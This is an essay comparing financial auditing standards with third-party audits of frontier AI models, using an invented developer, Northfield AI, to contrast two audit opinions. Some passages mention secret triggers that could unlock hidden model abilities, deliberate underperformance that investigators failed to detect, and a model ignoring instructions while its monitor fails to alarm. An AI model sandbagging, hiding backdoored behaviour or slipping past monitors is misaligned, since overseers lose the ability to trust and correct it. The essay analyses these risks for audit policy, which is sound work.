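A refusal can be a warning sign, so auditors may have to reassess the risk of fraud and consider whether to keep the client. Auditors who resign in Ireland must give the regulator their reasons within a month, according to IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026).

The rules also keep auditors from softening bad news. An auditor may not write that the accounts are fair "subject to" a problem, because the phrase is not clear or forceful enough. In the US, a disclaimer of opinion may not list the work the auditor did, and the auditor may not approve individual items in accounts they have declined to approve as a whole. Otherwise, readers might be reassured by a list of completed tests and overlook the missing opinion.

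An AI auditor could adopt most of these rules, but would need to distinguish evidence it never saw from evidence it saw but the developer removed before publication. By that test, Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report were not a scope limitation, but the canceled check of computing power was. That check probably mattered more for assessing how the company balances safety with progress than for METR's estimate of how fast the research was going.

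Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a developer refuses access without a good reason. They cite the international and US standards as precedents, but those standards mainly tell auditors to withhold approval. Neither allows an auditor to conclude that accounts are false just because a client withheld evidence. An adverse opinion requires evidence of a misstatement, and the PCAOB forbids auditors from using a disclaimer when they believe the accounts are wrong. An AI auditor who follows the precedent would write "we could not tell whether this model is dangerous" instead of "we conclude that it is". A regulator could still bar a developer from releasing a model until an auditor can tell whether it is dangerous.

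### Two opinions on one claim

Suppose an invented developer, Northfield AI, wants to tell customers that its model Lark 2.1 cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. An eager auditor might write:

> We have audited Lark 2.1 and obtained reasonable assurance that it is safe and cannot carry out a serious cyberattack.

No auditor could support this sentence. "Safe" has no agreed meaning here, and no number of failed attacks can show that a model "cannot" succeed. A reader would expect "reasonable assurance" to cover deception by Northfield. The opinion also has no date, so Northfield could keep quoting it after changing the model.

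A more careful auditor would first get Northfield to make a claim that someone can test, and might then write:

> Northfield AI claims that Lark 2.1, working alone, can break into fewer than one in ten networks of the kind in our published test plan. Our opinion covers only the weights, tools and filters that customers were using on October 30, 2026, which our full report identifies. For three months we had partial access to the model's internals, a version trained not to refuse requests, and samples of test logs. We also interviewed 12 employees of our choice. We gave the model ten attempts at each of 30 simulated networks, and it broke into none. Northfield did not let us see its fine-tuning data. In our opinion, except for the possible effects of any hidden behavior that those data might have revealed, the evidence supports the claim. We accepted without checking Northfield's list of its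 models and its statement that the version we tested is as capable as the public one. We assumed that nobody at Northfield was trying to deceive us, and we did not design our work to detect deception. We did not test whether the model could help a human attacker. This opinion expires on January 30, 2027, or earlier if Northfield makes any of the changes listed in our full report.

This is a qualified opinion in the accountant's sense. A stricter auditor might decline to give any opinion (a disclaimer), because a secret trigger could unlock the ability that Northfield says the model lacks. The choice between the two depends on whether customers mainly fear ordinary misuse or sabotage by someone who knows the trigger.

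The number of networks matters more than the number of attempts. If the model could break into one network in ten, the chance that it would fail on all 30 is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the result supports the claim at roughly the usual 95% confidence. Treating all 300 attempts as independent would suggest a limit of about 1% instead of 10%, but a model that fails on its first attempt at a network may well fail on the other nine.

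Northfield's marketing staff would prefer the first opinion because it is shorter and more reassuring. They might also quote only the words "the evidence supports the claim". Brundage and colleagues suggest letting the developer publish a summary if the auditor attests that it is fair. The 2024 NTIA report made the related suggestion that auditors disclose their methods and terms, because AI audits can cover very different questions.

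### Where the comparison is weakest

A financial auditor judges accounts against rules the company did not write. The PCAOB allows an unqualified opinion only if the accounts follow "the applicable financial reporting framework". Northfield and its auditor had to choose their own test, and another developer might choose an easier one. Accountants who evaluate AI have the same difficulty. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware says clients must first decide which risks to guard against, a process she calls "scope negotiation".

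Better rules may take time, because researchers disagree about the risks and how to measure them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure. An auditor can already check some narrower claims, such as whether the developer followed its own release procedure, but a developer with a weak procedure could easily pass that audit.

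AI developers also have no equivalent of double-entry bookkeeping, in which every transaction appears in at least two accounts. A company that invents sales, as Wirecard did, must also invent assets to match. If it invents €100 million of sales a year for three years, it has €300 million of false assets for an auditor to find. A developer that deletes a failed safety test doesn't have to invent anything to match, so no false balance builds up for later auditors to find. Compute accounting is only a partial substitute, because a single test uses too little compute to show up. Double entry has limits too, since Enron's books balanced even though its hedges were worthless when it needed them.

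Materiality is harder to define for AI than for financial statements, where an auditor can add up errors in euros and compare the total with a threshold. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, defines catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition specifies how bad the harm must be, but "foreseeable and material" leaves unclear whether a one-in-a-million chance counts. The definition is also changing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that a November version added a category for AI that improves itself.

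Two accounting errors of €1 million distort a total by at most €2 million, but two minor weaknesses in an AI system may be catastrophic together. Suppose a model sometimes ignores instructions, and the software that monitors it sometimes fails to raise an alarm. An auditor who examined each failure separately might call both immaterial, even if they tend to happen in the same situations.

AI developers also keep changing their products during an audit. If Northfield updated Lark every two weeks, its customers would be using a version six updates newer than the audited one by the end of a three-month audit. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues, like Gomez and colleagues, would check the fastest-changing things most often, but would also review each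 major release. The certificate would lapse automatically after a material change, though there is no agreed threshold for how large a change is material.

The most serious difference is the cost of being wrong. An investor with equal stakes in 200 companies loses 0.5% if an auditor misses a fraud and one company becomes worthless. People cannot spread the risk of a catastrophe in this way. Suppose developers release 50 powerful models a year, and for each there is a 0.1% chance that the auditor misses a flaw that leads to a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

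1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9% a year

Over ten years it rises to about 39%. These figures are invented, and regulators, developers and other safeguards might prevent the harm even when the auditor misses the flaw. But no AI auditor can currently show that the risk for each model is as low as 0.1%. The Northfield test is much weaker, because a model that could break into one network in 20 would still have a 21% chance of failing on all 30. Someone who used that model against 1,000 similar companies would break into about 50.

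### Whether to call it an audit

Some people would exclude deception from AI audits for now and tell readers about the exclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend roughly this in the near term, suggesting AAL-1 and AAL-2 while research continues on the higher levels. Auditors could begin immediately, and many safety failures are probably honest mistakes that they could find. But readers may ignore the warning, and the opinion is least reliable for dishonest developers, who have the most to gain from a favorable one.

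Deeper access is worth having, but an auditor who gets it should not promise to detect all deception. Some would pay for access deep enough to do so, since the largest developers can afford it and a catastrophe would cost far more, but money cannot yet buy that. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. Investigators in the UK-led experiment on deliberate underperformance had deep access and still failed.

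A third group would avoid the word "audit" because it suggests more certainty than AI evaluators can offer. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says AI auditors "will act like financial accounting firms". The comparison helps explain the idea to voters, but many people already expect too much of accounting firms. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. After an accident, for example, a developer might cite a favorable report that never covered the cause.

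Accountants are also cautious about the vocabulary, although many want the work. Supkis Cheek prefers "assurance over AI" to "AI audit", partly because people might think "AI audit" means using AI to audit accounts. She warns that even "assurance" is a regulated term in many cases, so her company calls its product an "evaluation report". Journal of Accountancy also quotes Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA, who says accountants' credibility and skills make them well placed to provide assurance about AI. Desai reports that the AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company now offer a joint product that combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls over customers' data with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

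Lawmakers have not settled on what to call an AI audit. Illinois requires an "audit", while *The Frontier Act* uses "assessment" and would license the organizations that conduct assessments. Replacing "audit" with another word would not help much if readers came to trust the new word just as blindly. "Audit" also carries useful expectations, such as independence and a public regulator, that a developer could more easily avoid by hiring an "evaluator".

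The case for restricting a term is strongest for "reasonable assurance", because accountants have defined it to cover misstatements caused by fraud. An AI auditor who assumes the developer is honest should not use it. Using the word "audit" is easier to defend if the auditor states the level of assurance and the assumption about deception in the same paragraph as the conclusion, so that a customer who reads only that paragraph will see them.
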